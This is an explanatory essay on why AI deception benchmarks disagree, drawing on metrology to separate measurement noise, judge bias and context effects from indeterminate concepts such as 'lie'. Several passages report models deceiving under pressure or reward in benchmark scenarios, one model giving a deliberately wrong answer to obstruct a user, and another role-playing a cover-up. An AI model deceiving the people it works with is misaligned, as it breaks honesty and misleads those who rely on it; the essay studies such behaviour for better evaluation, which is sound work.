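# Telling measurement noise from indeterminate concepts in AI evaluation

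## What could make two tests of the same AI model disagree?

AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers, government institutes and academic groups test language models for honesty, deception and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in). They use the scores to compare models and to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Tests of these properties often give inconsistent results, partly because the tests have faults and perhaps also because words such as "lie" and "deceive" are not precise enough to settle whether they apply to some of a model's behaviour. In those cases, there would be no correct answer for even a perfect test to measure.

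Suppose two teams test the same language model for lying. They find that it lies in 12% of scenarios on test A and 41% on test B. The model did not change between the tests, and each team followed its own procedure correctly.

### What goes into a score

A team that builds such a test writes a set of scenarios in which the model could gain something by misleading someone. The team runs the model on them and keeps the transcripts. Then a person or, more often, a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) reads each transcript against a written rule and marks it as a lie or not. The score is the share of transcripts with a mark against them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, a benchmark for deception in AI agents, write it as a formula:

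p(M, c) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[J(xᵢ, τᵢ) = deceptive]

Here M is the model, c the conditions of the test, N the number of scenarios, xᵢ a scenario and τᵢ the record of what the model wrote and did in it. J is the judge's verdict, and the bracket equals 1 if the verdict is "deceptive" and 0 otherwise. Only τᵢ comes from the model. The evaluators chose the scenarios, prompts, sampling settings, scoring rule and judge, which together make up the instrument.

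Lying is a construct, a property that evaluators can't observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs such as mathematical reasoning with things one can count, such as correct answers to the linear algebra questions in a textbook. It argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it moves from what the evaluators counted. By that standard, calling a model a liar requires more evidence than reporting that a judge marked 41% of its transcripts as containing lies.

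The measurand lies between the count and the construct. *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's vocabulary for all the measuring sciences, defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". In one of its examples, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, so someone who measures the rod at 23 °C has measured a slightly different length and has to correct for the temperature. "How often the model lies" is a much looser specification because it leaves out whom the model is talking to, what is at stake, and whether keeping quiet counts.

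Measurement errors can be random or systematic. JCGM calls an error random if it varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, like a kitchen scale that reads a few grams high and then a few grams low. Averaging enough readings mostly removes it. A systematic error stays constant or changes in a predictable way. A scale that reads 50 grams when empty adds 50 grams to everything, so averaging a hundred weighings of the same flour gives a precise result that is still 50 grams too high. The remedy, as JCGM notes, is a correction, which requires knowing about the error.

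### Five explanations of the gap

The disagreement might be due to chance alone. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same scenario can produce a lie in one run and the truth in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmful requests and found that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, while ten or more runs per prompt gave 98% reliability. Averages over many tasks vary less. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a set of software tasks, and found that the overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. If random error explains the invented case, the two scores should converge as both teams add scenarios and repeat their runs. But chance alone is unlikely to produce a 29-point gap unless the tests were very small.

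Collecting more data does not correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a procedure for auditing AI systems, gives the rates of deception that three judge models found in identical transcripts: 80% with Opus 4.7, 82% with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Grok 4.3. The 15-point difference therefore came entirely from the judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that variation from the choice of judge and prompt does not shrink as the number of items grows. As a test gets larger, the usual error bars therefore get narrower and become less likely to contain the right value.

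Calibration should correct systematic error. The team runs the judge on transcripts with known labels, measures its error, and adjusts the score. If test B's judge flags too many transcripts, the corrected figure falls from 41% towards 12%. But this depends on having a source of known labels. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared four judge models on 600 responses and cautions that agreement between judges is not accuracy, because those responses have no ground-truth label of deception. The 15 points in *ASSERT* count as error only if there was a right answer.

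Both scores could also be correct. Xu and colleagues wrote each of their 1,532 scenarios in two versions with the same facts, materials and tools. The neutral version contained only routine requirements. The other added an inducement, which could be pressure, a reward, a gap in oversight or a conflict between goals. On long tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 1.5% of the neutral scenarios and 47.8% of the induced ones. Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 53.1% to 78.6%, so Claude deceived more often than Grok in the neutral version and less often in the induced one. This is context-dependence, in which a definite property takes different values in different situations, as the boiling point of water does at different altitudes.

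If context-dependence explains the gap between tests A and B, modelling the conditions should remove the gap. The teams would record the pressures and rewards in each scenario, estimate the rate of lying for each combination, and find that their figures agree wherever the conditions match. The modelling may take some care, because the effects of inducements do not simply add up. When Xu and colleagues combined inducements in tests of Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, and outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that the model recognised the heavier manipulation more easily.

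Two tests can also disagree because of ambiguity, when one word stands for several properties, each of which may be definite. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish three ways of misleading someone: stating a falsehood, leaving out a relevant truth, and saying something technically true that misleads by its framing. All 50 benchmarks in their survey test for falsehoods, 18% test for omissions, and three touch on misleading framing. Definitions of deception also differ on whether it requires a goal. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically gives people false beliefs, including a citation made up by a model that had no goal in doing so, whereas Xu and colleagues require goal-directed behaviour.

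Two tests can disagree because they define the same term differently. Suppose test A counts only false statements and test B also counts omissions. If the teams score both sets of transcripts separately for false statements and for omissions, the two tests' figures should match in each category.

Even if the teams run plenty of scenarios, calibrate their judges, match the conditions and agree to count only statements that the model believes to be false, they may still disagree about particular transcripts. There may be nothing further about the model for either team to discover. A case is indeterminate if the concept does not settle it even for someone who knows all the facts about the model.

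A possible example comes from Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and must hide an incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in character, with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK's scoring rule counts that reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation, and they think it unclear whether the reply is a lie, fiction or a performance on request. Labelling a reply as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which they consider difficult to establish at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst.

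Gemini may have had a definite belief that is hard to measure, or nothing in the model may correspond to what the question asks about. These two cases look much alike from the outside, and philosophers disagree about whether evidence could ever separate them. Indeterminacy predicts only that some disagreement will remain after researchers collect more data, calibrate the tests, model the conditions and split the definition. An undiscovered systematic error would have the same effect, so it is easy to claim indeterminacy too early.

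### Clear cases and borderline cases

Indeterminacy comes in degrees. A man of two metres is tall and a man of a metre and a half is not, and we can keep using the word "tall" even though some heights in between are not clearly either. Deception seems similar. If a model's written reasoning sets out a plan to mislead someone and the model carries it out, the case is clear enough, and Smith and colleagues regard labels of that sort as generally unambiguous. An agent that fails to download a file and reports the failure is just as clearly not deceptive.

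Other transcripts fall between these. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user claims that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained, in the next sentence, that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Giving a wrong answer to obstruct someone sounds like deception, but a deceiver would not usually admit it immediately.

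Cases like this could produce the whole gap between tests A and B. The transcripts from both tests might be 12% clear lies, 59% clearly not lies, and 29% borderline. One team could then report 12% by counting only the clear lies, and the other could report 41% by counting everything one could reasonably call a lie, without either making a mistake.

The size of the borderline region varies. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, 94% of the items were safe. The variation in scores was concentrated in the other 6%, which were borderline cases where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that benchmarks' rankings of models agree much more for some types of harm than for others. One interpretation it offers is that test-makers more easily converge on harms they can describe as concrete behaviour.

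Test-makers often discard borderline cases. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, cites a review in which 94% of such benchmarks disclosed uncertainty about their item labels, often by setting a minimum level of agreement between raters and dropping items that fell below it. *Confidently Deceptive* likewise excludes responses that human annotators labelled "Unclear" when it calculates how well its judge matches the annotators. Dropping these cases makes the test cleaner, but it also removes the items that would have shown how indeterminate the concept is.

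### Why the diagnosis matters

If the gap between tests A and B is noise, the teams need more scenarios and a judge whose errors they know. If the concept is loose, those changes will make the two results more precise, but the results will still disagree. The teams then need a narrower question. "How often does the model report success after a tool has returned an error, with a deadline at stake?" has far fewer borderline cases than "How often does the model lie?", although it covers less of what people wanted to know when they asked about lying.

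Disagreement between tests can affect regulatory decisions. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the high-risk class have more obligations. A regulator who set a limit of 25% on lying would pass the invented model on test A and fail it on test B. A developer whose model scored 41% has an incentive to say that lying is a vague concept, when the model may in fact lie under pressure and test A never applied any.

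Published benchmarks seldom give readers enough information to tell whether a disagreement comes from measurement noise or an indeterminate concept. The largest survey of the problem, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning is contested or unclear. Together with the benchmarks that gave no definition, this means about 59% had a contested or missing definition. A separate tally in the appendix (225 contested phenomena, 27 undefined and 203 widely agreed) puts the share at 55%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

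The survey has some measurement noise. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so differences of a few percentage points in its results mean little. Its sample ends in 2024 and consists mostly of tests of ability, with only 8.1% on alignment, where Bean and colleagues say contested definitions are common. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an article for a wider audience, Bean, Hafner and colleagues trace the trouble to a change in what people test. A decade ago people tested the recognition of handwritten digits, and now they test "reasoning" or "harmlessness".

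In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Without those intervals, someone who reads a rate of 12% in one paper and 41% in another cannot tell whether chance would explain the difference.

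## How much of the disagreement can random variation explain?

Confidence intervals around the scores of tests A and B would help only if they covered all the random variation in each test. Metrologists, who study measurement, account for such variation with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists the sources of uncertainty in a result, the size of each, and their combined size. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2008) sets out this method, which grew from a survey of national laboratories by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in the late 1970s. Almost all of the 21 laboratories that replied wanted an agreed way to express uncertainty, but they had no consensus on what it should be.

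### Building a budget

Each source in a budget has a variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which metrologists call a standard uncertainty when it describes doubt about a result. Unlike standard uncertainties, the variances of independent sources add up. A team therefore lists the sources, estimates the variance of each, divides it by the number of independent draws the test averages over, adds the results and takes the square root.

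Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, works through an uncertainty budget for a length of 50 mm. The instrument's calibration contributes 0.015 mm, the scatter of repeated readings 0.010 mm and the instrument's limited resolution 0.0029 mm. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined uncertainty of 0.018 mm, which Piano doubles to get a range that should contain the true length about 95% of the time. Calibration accounts for about two thirds of the variance, so even if the repeated readings agreed perfectly, the combined uncertainty would only fall to 0.015 mm.

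JCGM distinguishes two ways of estimating a variance. A Type A estimate comes from statistical methods, usually applied to repeated measurements, and a Type B estimate comes from any other information. JCGM's vocabulary entry *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty* lists calibration certificates, published values and "limits deduced through personal experience" among its examples. Suppose a team has only one judge model, but thinks from experience that another judge could move the score by slightly more than five percentage points in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard uncertainty is then the half-width of the range divided by √3, or about 0.03, and the variance is about 0.0009.

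Types A and B do not correspond to random and systematic error. A judge's harshness is a systematic error within one test. But if the team would have been equally happy with several other judges, it in effect drew one judge from a group whose harshness varies. The uncertainty budget can then include harshness as a variance.

### The budget for test B

A facet is a feature of the test that the team could have chosen differently. Tests of language models have at least five: the scenarios, the repeated samples from the model, the phrasing of the prompts, the judge, and the software around the model, which gives it tools and runs it step by step. The software can matter a good deal. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six versions of such software. The published intervals, which reflect only the variation between reruns of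 the same 89 tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation due to software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Suppose test B consists of plain conversations, so we can ignore software. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran the model ten times on each, using one phrasing and one judge. The judge marked 410 of the 1,000 transcripts as lies. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.41 × 0.59 / 1,000), or about 0.016. This formula assumes the 1,000 transcripts are independent, but they come from only 100 scenarios and share a phrasing and a judge.

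Each transcript scores 0 or 1, and the variance of those scores is 0.41 × 0.59, or about 0.24. We assume that 0.04 of this is variance between scenarios, because the model lies more readily in some than in others, and that 0.20 is variance between repeated samples of the same scenario. Rewording the prompts changes the overall score with a standard deviation of five percentage points, or a variance of 0.0025. The judge's variance is 0.0009, as estimated above.

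| Source | Variance of one draw | Draws in test B | Contribution | Contribution with ten phrasings and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 0.04 | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Repeated samples | 0.20 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Phrasing | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
| Judge | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Total variance | | | 0.0040 | 0.00115 |
| Standard uncertainty | | | 0.063 | 0.034 |

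The standard uncertainty is four times the naive figure. More scenarios and samples would hardly reduce it, since even an unlimited number would leave an uncertainty of 0.058 from the phrasing and the judge. Using ten phrasings and three judges would cut the standard uncertainty to 0.034. The team would not need more model runs, because it could use a different phrasing for each of a scenario's ten samples, but the judges would have to read 3,000 transcripts in total instead of 1,000.

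Test A's rate of 0.12 leaves less room for the scores to vary (0.12 × 0.88 is about 0.106), so with the same design and the same variances for phrasing and judge, its budget totals about 0.0037. The variance of the gap between the two tests is the sum of their variances, 0.0077, and its square root is 0.088. The gap of 0.29 is therefore about 3.3 combined standard uncertainties, compared with more than 15 by the naive formula. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the budgets are right, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in a thousand comparisons.

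This calculation assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent. As Piano explains, correlated sources of error require extra terms. If both teams used the same judge, and it was equally harsh on both sets of transcripts, its harshness would raise both scores without changing the gap between them. The gap would then be about 3.8 combined standard uncertainties.

The budgets also leave out interactions, where the effect of one facet depends on another. For example, a judge might be harsh only under some phrasings. With one phrasing and one judge, the full variance of that interaction enters the total, however many scenarios there are. An interaction variance of 0.001 in each test would reduce the gap to 2.9.

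### Where the variances come from

The variances for phrasing and judge can't be estimated from Test B's data, because the team used only one phrasing and one judge. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates them from a crossed design, in which every scenario runs under every phrasing and every judge marks every transcript.

Suppose judge X finds lies in 36% of transcripts under one phrasing and 44% under another, while judge Y finds 42% and 50%. Judge Y's rate is six points higher under both phrasings, and the second phrasing adds eight points for both judges. If judge Y had instead found 42% and 44%, the gap between the judges would depend on the phrasing, which is an interaction. Without crossing, the team might have given each judge a different phrasing and seen only 36% and 50%. It could not then have divided the 14-point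 difference between the phrasing and the judge.

The averages also differ because of sampling, and the team has to subtract the variance this adds. Suppose the team runs all of test B under ten phrasings, with 1,000 transcripts for each, and the ten scores have a variance of 0.0027. Sampling accounts for 0.20/1,000, or 0.0002, which leaves 0.0025 for phrasing. In practice, a statistical program estimates all the components at once by fitting a mixed model with a separate random term for each facet and interaction.

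*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. In the simulation, three language models rated 120 requests under four wordings of the instructions, five times each. Agreement between repeated ratings from the same model and wording was about .93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, was only .74.

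The difference depends on what counts as error. Real differences between the requests had a variance of 1.089. Which requests scored higher than others also depended on the wording (0.052), the model (0.154) and the particular combination of the two (0.072). Reruns added 0.108. Dividing 1.089 by the total of 1.475 gives .74. A team that only reruns one model with one wording can't separate the wording, model and combination effects from real differences between requests, because those effects stay the same on every run. It therefore counts them as real differences and gets 1.367/1.475, or .93.

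Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any actual judge. In a case like this, extra ratings improve reliability more when they vary the model and wording. Rating each request five times instead of once, with the same model and wording, raises reliability from .74 to .78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to .88.

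Messing's estimates come from real judges. On 141 items from AILuminate, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Judges' disagreements about particular items added 16.7%, and the interaction of judge and prompt added 12.4%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as one of each and cut the error by only another 5%.

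The results were quite different for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key and no judge. Differences between questions within a subject category made up 72.2% of the variance. A team that tests for lying therefore can't assume that its variance breaks down the same way as another benchmark's. Most of the variance in the invented test B comes from phrasing, but a real test for lying might look more like AILuminate.

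Deciding which phrasings to compare is also difficult. Messing tried a fifth prompt for MMLU that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. If it had been included and the cut-off answers marked wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%.

Researchers disagree about which changes to a judge's prompt count as rephrasing. Kishore would vary the order of the descriptions in the scoring guide, the role that the prompt gives the judge, and the output format, but would rule out a rewording that adds a criterion. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allows only typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and treats a reordered scoring guide as a new instrument that needs its own check. A team that follows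 the stricter rule will probably find less variance from phrasing, but it will learn less about how the results would change if another team wrote the prompts.

Even with a clear rule, a handful of phrasings gives a poor estimate of how much results vary with phrasing. The estimated variance in average severity across Kishore's four wordings was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. If the standard deviation due to phrasing were just under ten points in both tests A and B, instead of five, the gap between them would be only two combined standard uncertainties, and chance would be a fairly plausible explanation. The teams should try many more than four phrasings before ruling out chance.

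### Which scenarios is the score about?

A team can treat its 100 scenarios as everything it wants to measure or as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), names the quantity being measured in each case. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions similar to those.

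Ignoring variation from phrasing and judge, the standard uncertainty for test B is √0.0002, or 0.014, if the score describes only those 100 scenarios, and √0.0006, or 0.024, if it describes all scenarios of that kind. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out. People who ask how often a model lies seldom care about a particular list of 100 scenarios, so they usually need the wider interval.

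Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. The two methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, and the mixed models gave narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about the questions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

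The mixed models also split the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. NIST's example is a pair of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. One task has word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. When a question was repeated, the AI models were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their results varied more between table questions than between logic questions.

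Test B's team could use the same split to learn how much the model's lying depends on the scenario and how much on chance. A model that always lies in 41 of the scenarios and never in the other 59 would score 41%, and so would a model that lies 41% of the time in every scenario. Most of the variance in the invented budget is within scenarios, so the model is closer to the second description, and whether it lies in a given scenario is largely a matter of chance. The team could learn this only by repeating scenarios. If it wanted just the average rate, it would do better to run 1,000 different scenarios once each, which would reduce the combined contribution of scenarios and sampling from 0.0006 to 0.00024.

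### Why rerunning the judge is not enough

The easiest check on a judge is to run it again on the same transcripts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that this measures only the noise from sampling the judge's words, because the phrasing of its instructions stays fixed. In a pilot with 20 responses, the judge gave identical scores on both runs, which yields a perfect coefficient of 1.000 no matter how bad the judge is.

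Zhu proposes having a judge score each of 210 responses under three phrasings of the scoring instruction, and tested this design in simulation. One simulated judge always gave a response the same score under the same phrasing, so rerunning it without changing the phrasing would have shown no error. The design still detected a phrasing variance of 0.177 on average. But with only three phrasings, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.183 across simulated studies, which is larger than the average estimate. Zhu has not yet run the design on a real judge.

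Other reliability statistics can mislead because they depend on the set of answers being judged. In Zhu's main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against checklists of ten points, and Zhu knew which points each answer contained. KR-20, a common statistic for how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same, so the 0.52 reflects the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability. Comparing the verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, because it showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Almost all its errors were therefore lenient.

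Language models' errors may also be structured differently from people's. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under three kinds of prompt. They defined the error as the squared difference between a rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students had learned, both standardised. They then divided the variance in that error among the models, the prompts, the transcripts and the aspects of teaching assessed.

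For human experts, 59% of the variance depended on the aspect of teaching and its combination with the particular lesson. Hardy and Kim expected this, because some aspects of teaching are more closely tied to learning than others. For language models, the corresponding share was about 15%. The choice of model by itself accounted for 7% and the choice of prompt for 2%. The combination of model, aspect and transcript accounted for 19%, and the combination of model, prompt and transcript for 14%. Hardy and Kim caution that the two analyses have different facets, so the absolute figures are not directly comparable.

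If judges of deception behave similarly, a budget like test B's leaves out some of the most important terms for individual transcripts. A team can correct a judge that is consistently six points too harsh by subtracting six points, but no such correction works for a judge that is too harsh on some transcripts and too lenient on others, in a pattern that changes with the prompt. Many of those errors would cancel in an average over 100 scenarios, so they matter less for the overall rate than for decisions about single transcripts.

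### What the budget leaves out

A gap of 3.3 combined standard uncertainties suggests that the sources of uncertainty in the two budgets do not fully explain the disagreement. Metrologists call this unexplained spread dark uncertainty. We cannot tell its cause from the calculation alone. It could be an unnoticed error, a real difference between the situations in the two tests, or a loose definition of lying. Variance between judges also does not show whether one of them made a mistake, since both verdicts may be reasonable on some transcripts.

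Errors that all the judges share are harder to find, because the variance between judges reflects only how they differ from one another. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making the language models, but not the human raters, score longer answers higher. The models' average still correlated at .88 with the human average and met the usual standards for agreement. The preference for length made the ratings look more reliable, because it counted as a real difference between the answers. Kishore exposed it only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. The problem may well arise with real judges, since Hardy and Kim found that language models' ratings agreed more with one another than with experts' ratings.

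The scenarios can have a similar fault. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark with no coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates. JCGM's method likewise deals with the "known or suspected" components of error, so the table omits any source that nobody suspects. If test A never put the model under pressure and test B always did, neither team's data would contain any variation in pressure, and neither budget would include it.

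## Where does a loose definition show up in an uncertainty budget?

An uncertainty budget can have a line for the definition itself. JCGM's vocabulary calls this component definitional uncertainty and describes it as "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". According to its notes, this is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand, and any change in the definition's detail changes it. Better instruments and more readings therefore can't reduce the uncertainty below this minimum, but a more detailed definition can lower the minimum.

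A metal pin that should be round but is slightly oval might measure 19.98 mm across at its narrowest and 20.02 mm at its widest. "The diameter" is a precise enough description if the answer is only needed to the nearest tenth of a millimetre. To the nearest hundredth, there are several correct answers, and even a perfect micrometer would give different readings at different angles. Someone who has to push the pin through a hole needs the diameter of the smallest ring that fits over it, which is 20.02 mm. The average width over all angles, about 20.00 mm, is better for estimating the pin's weight.

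The minimum uncertainty may be much larger for the rate of lying in the invented test B. Suppose, as before, that 12% of the transcripts are clear lies and 29% are borderline. If the definition of "lie" doesn't settle the borderline cases, any rate from 12% to 41% is compatible with it. The team could enter this range in its budget the same way it entered the judge's harshness. Dividing the half-width of 0.145 by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.084, or a variance of 0.0070.

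This line is larger than the rest of the budget combined, which came to 0.0040. It raises the standard uncertainty of test B from 0.063 to 0.105. Using ten phrasings and three judges nearly halved the original figure, but with this line included, it would only reduce the uncertainty to 0.090.

The calculation has two problems. If judges differ because they read "lie" differently, the line for the judge already includes some of the definitional uncertainty, so the team has counted that part twice. Dividing by √3 also assumes that there is one correct rate and that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 12% and 41%.

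### Does uncertainty require a true value?

Metrologists are arguing about that assumption. The current edition of JCGM's vocabulary defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values attributed to a measurand. JCGM's 2023 introductory guide instead calls it the "doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after a measurement.

Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, argue against the newer wording. They belong to the working group responsible for the vocabulary but do not write on its behalf. They object that doubt is a psychological state, and ask whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts. They also object that the new wording refers to a true value, which laboratories generally do not know, while the old one concerns the values they report.

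Mari and colleagues' most relevant objection is that "the true value" implies there is only one. The newer definition would then apply only to measurands with no definitional uncertainty, and they think most everyday measurands have some. The oval pin's "diameter" is an example. Two people who both know the pin's exact shape may report 19.99 mm and 20.01 mm without being in doubt about anything.

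There are also good arguments for the newer definition. Possolo (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, traces it to Possolo's 2015 guide for NIST and, before that, to a 1999 beginner's guide by Stephanie Bell of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In Possolo's version, a probability distribution over the possible values of the measurand fully describes the doubt. Bich (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty*, a presentation for a JCGM webinar, argues that the old definition wrongly equates uncertainty with the standard uncertainty, which is only one way to express it. Some results need a whole distribution or a set of correlated uncertainties.

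Bich adds that the newer wording extends easily to categories, including the classifications that AI systems make. This seems right for a judge's verdicts. "Lie" and "not a lie" are not numbers, so it's hard to say what their dispersion would be, but one can doubt whether a verdict is correct. Bich also expects no change in how laboratories do their calculations.

Bich deals with measurands that have many values by citing a passage from JCGM's older guide: if only a distribution of values can represent something, the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution. For the pin, these could be the narrowest and widest diameters, each of which has a single value. For test B, they could be the rate of clear lies, 12%, and the rate of clear and borderline lies together, 41%. This works well for the pin, which can be measured at every angle, but less well for lying, because people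 may also disagree about which transcripts are borderline.

The dispute is unresolved. About 900 people attended the webinar in July 2025, and two thirds of the roughly 450 who gave an opinion favoured the new definition, although half also wanted more justification for it. According to JCGM's background note for the webinar, its two working groups had reached a consensus. But the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record that they could not agree, and that the draft of the next vocabulary therefore keeps the old definition. That draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to a vote between April and July 2026 and still has an entry for definitional uncertainty.

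For test B, the old definition lets a team include the whole range from 12% to 41% in its uncertainty, whether the range comes from ignorance or from a loosely defined word. The new definition allows this only if there is a single correct rate. A team can avoid choosing between the definitions by reporting the range separately from the 0.063.

### Dark uncertainty

Most teams do not include a line for the definition in their uncertainty budgets. A loose definition may then show up only as dark uncertainty, where results differ by more than the budgets predict.

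Such discrepancies are common in chemistry. Thompson and Ellison's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) describes a comparison in which laboratories measured lead in tuna. The laboratories' reported uncertainties implied that their results would have a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million, but the actual figure was 0.122, about four times as large. Thompson and Ellison blame this sort of discrepancy partly on sources of error that laboratories overlook, such as losses while extracting a substance from food. They also note that laboratories often estimate their precision with finely ground, well-mixed materials, which are easier to analyse than ordinary samples. Evaluators do something similar if they check a judge model only on transcripts that human annotators found easy to label.

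Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, a study from NIST, analysed dark uncertainty in measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide, of the kind that chip manufacturers etch. An industry roadmap wants manufacturers to measure the width of isolated lines to within ±0.17 nm by 2028, and recommends combining different methods to achieve this. Dixson and colleagues looked at three results from an earlier comparison, with 95% intervals:

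| Method | Width |
|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscopy, which sends electrons through a thin slice | 12.9 ± 0.3 nm |
| Scanning electron microscopy, which moves an electron beam over the surface | 13.4 ± 0.2 nm |
| Small-angle X-ray scattering, which infers the shape from a diffraction pattern | 12.6 ± 0.3 nm |

The intervals for scanning microscopy and X-ray scattering do not overlap. How much this matters depends on the statistical model used to combine the results. A common-mean model assumes that all three methods measure the same width without bias, so their results differ only because of the errors in their budgets. It weights each result by one over its variance. With the rounded figures above, this gives about 13.1 ± 0.15 nm, which is more precise than any of the three results and seems to meet the roadmap's target. That uncertainty would be the same however far apart the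 three widths were, because it depends only on the budgets.

A random-effects model adds a term for each method:

yᵢ = μ + δᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the result from method i and μ is the consensus width. The error εᵢ has the variance stated in the method's budget. The extra term δᵢ is a deviation particular to that method, and the dark uncertainty τ is the standard deviation of these deviations. If τ is zero, the model reduces to the common-mean model.

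We can estimate τ roughly by subtraction. The variance of the three widths is 0.163 nm². The budgets, with standard uncertainties of about 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15 nm, account for an average of 0.018 nm² of this. That leaves 0.145 nm², and its square root gives a τ of about 0.38 nm. Dixson and colleagues' fuller calculation gives a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3 nm. Their consensus width is 13.0 nm with a total uncertainty of ±0.8 nm, and they find that the common-mean model understates that uncertainty by up to a factor of five.

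Some of the spread could come from the definition of width, because the sides of a real line slope. If a line is 30 nm tall and each side leans inwards by two degrees, it is about 2 nm wider at the bottom than at the top, which is far more than the roadmap's ±0.17 nm. If a specification gives "the linewidth" without a height, a range of answers is correct, as with the diameter of the pin.

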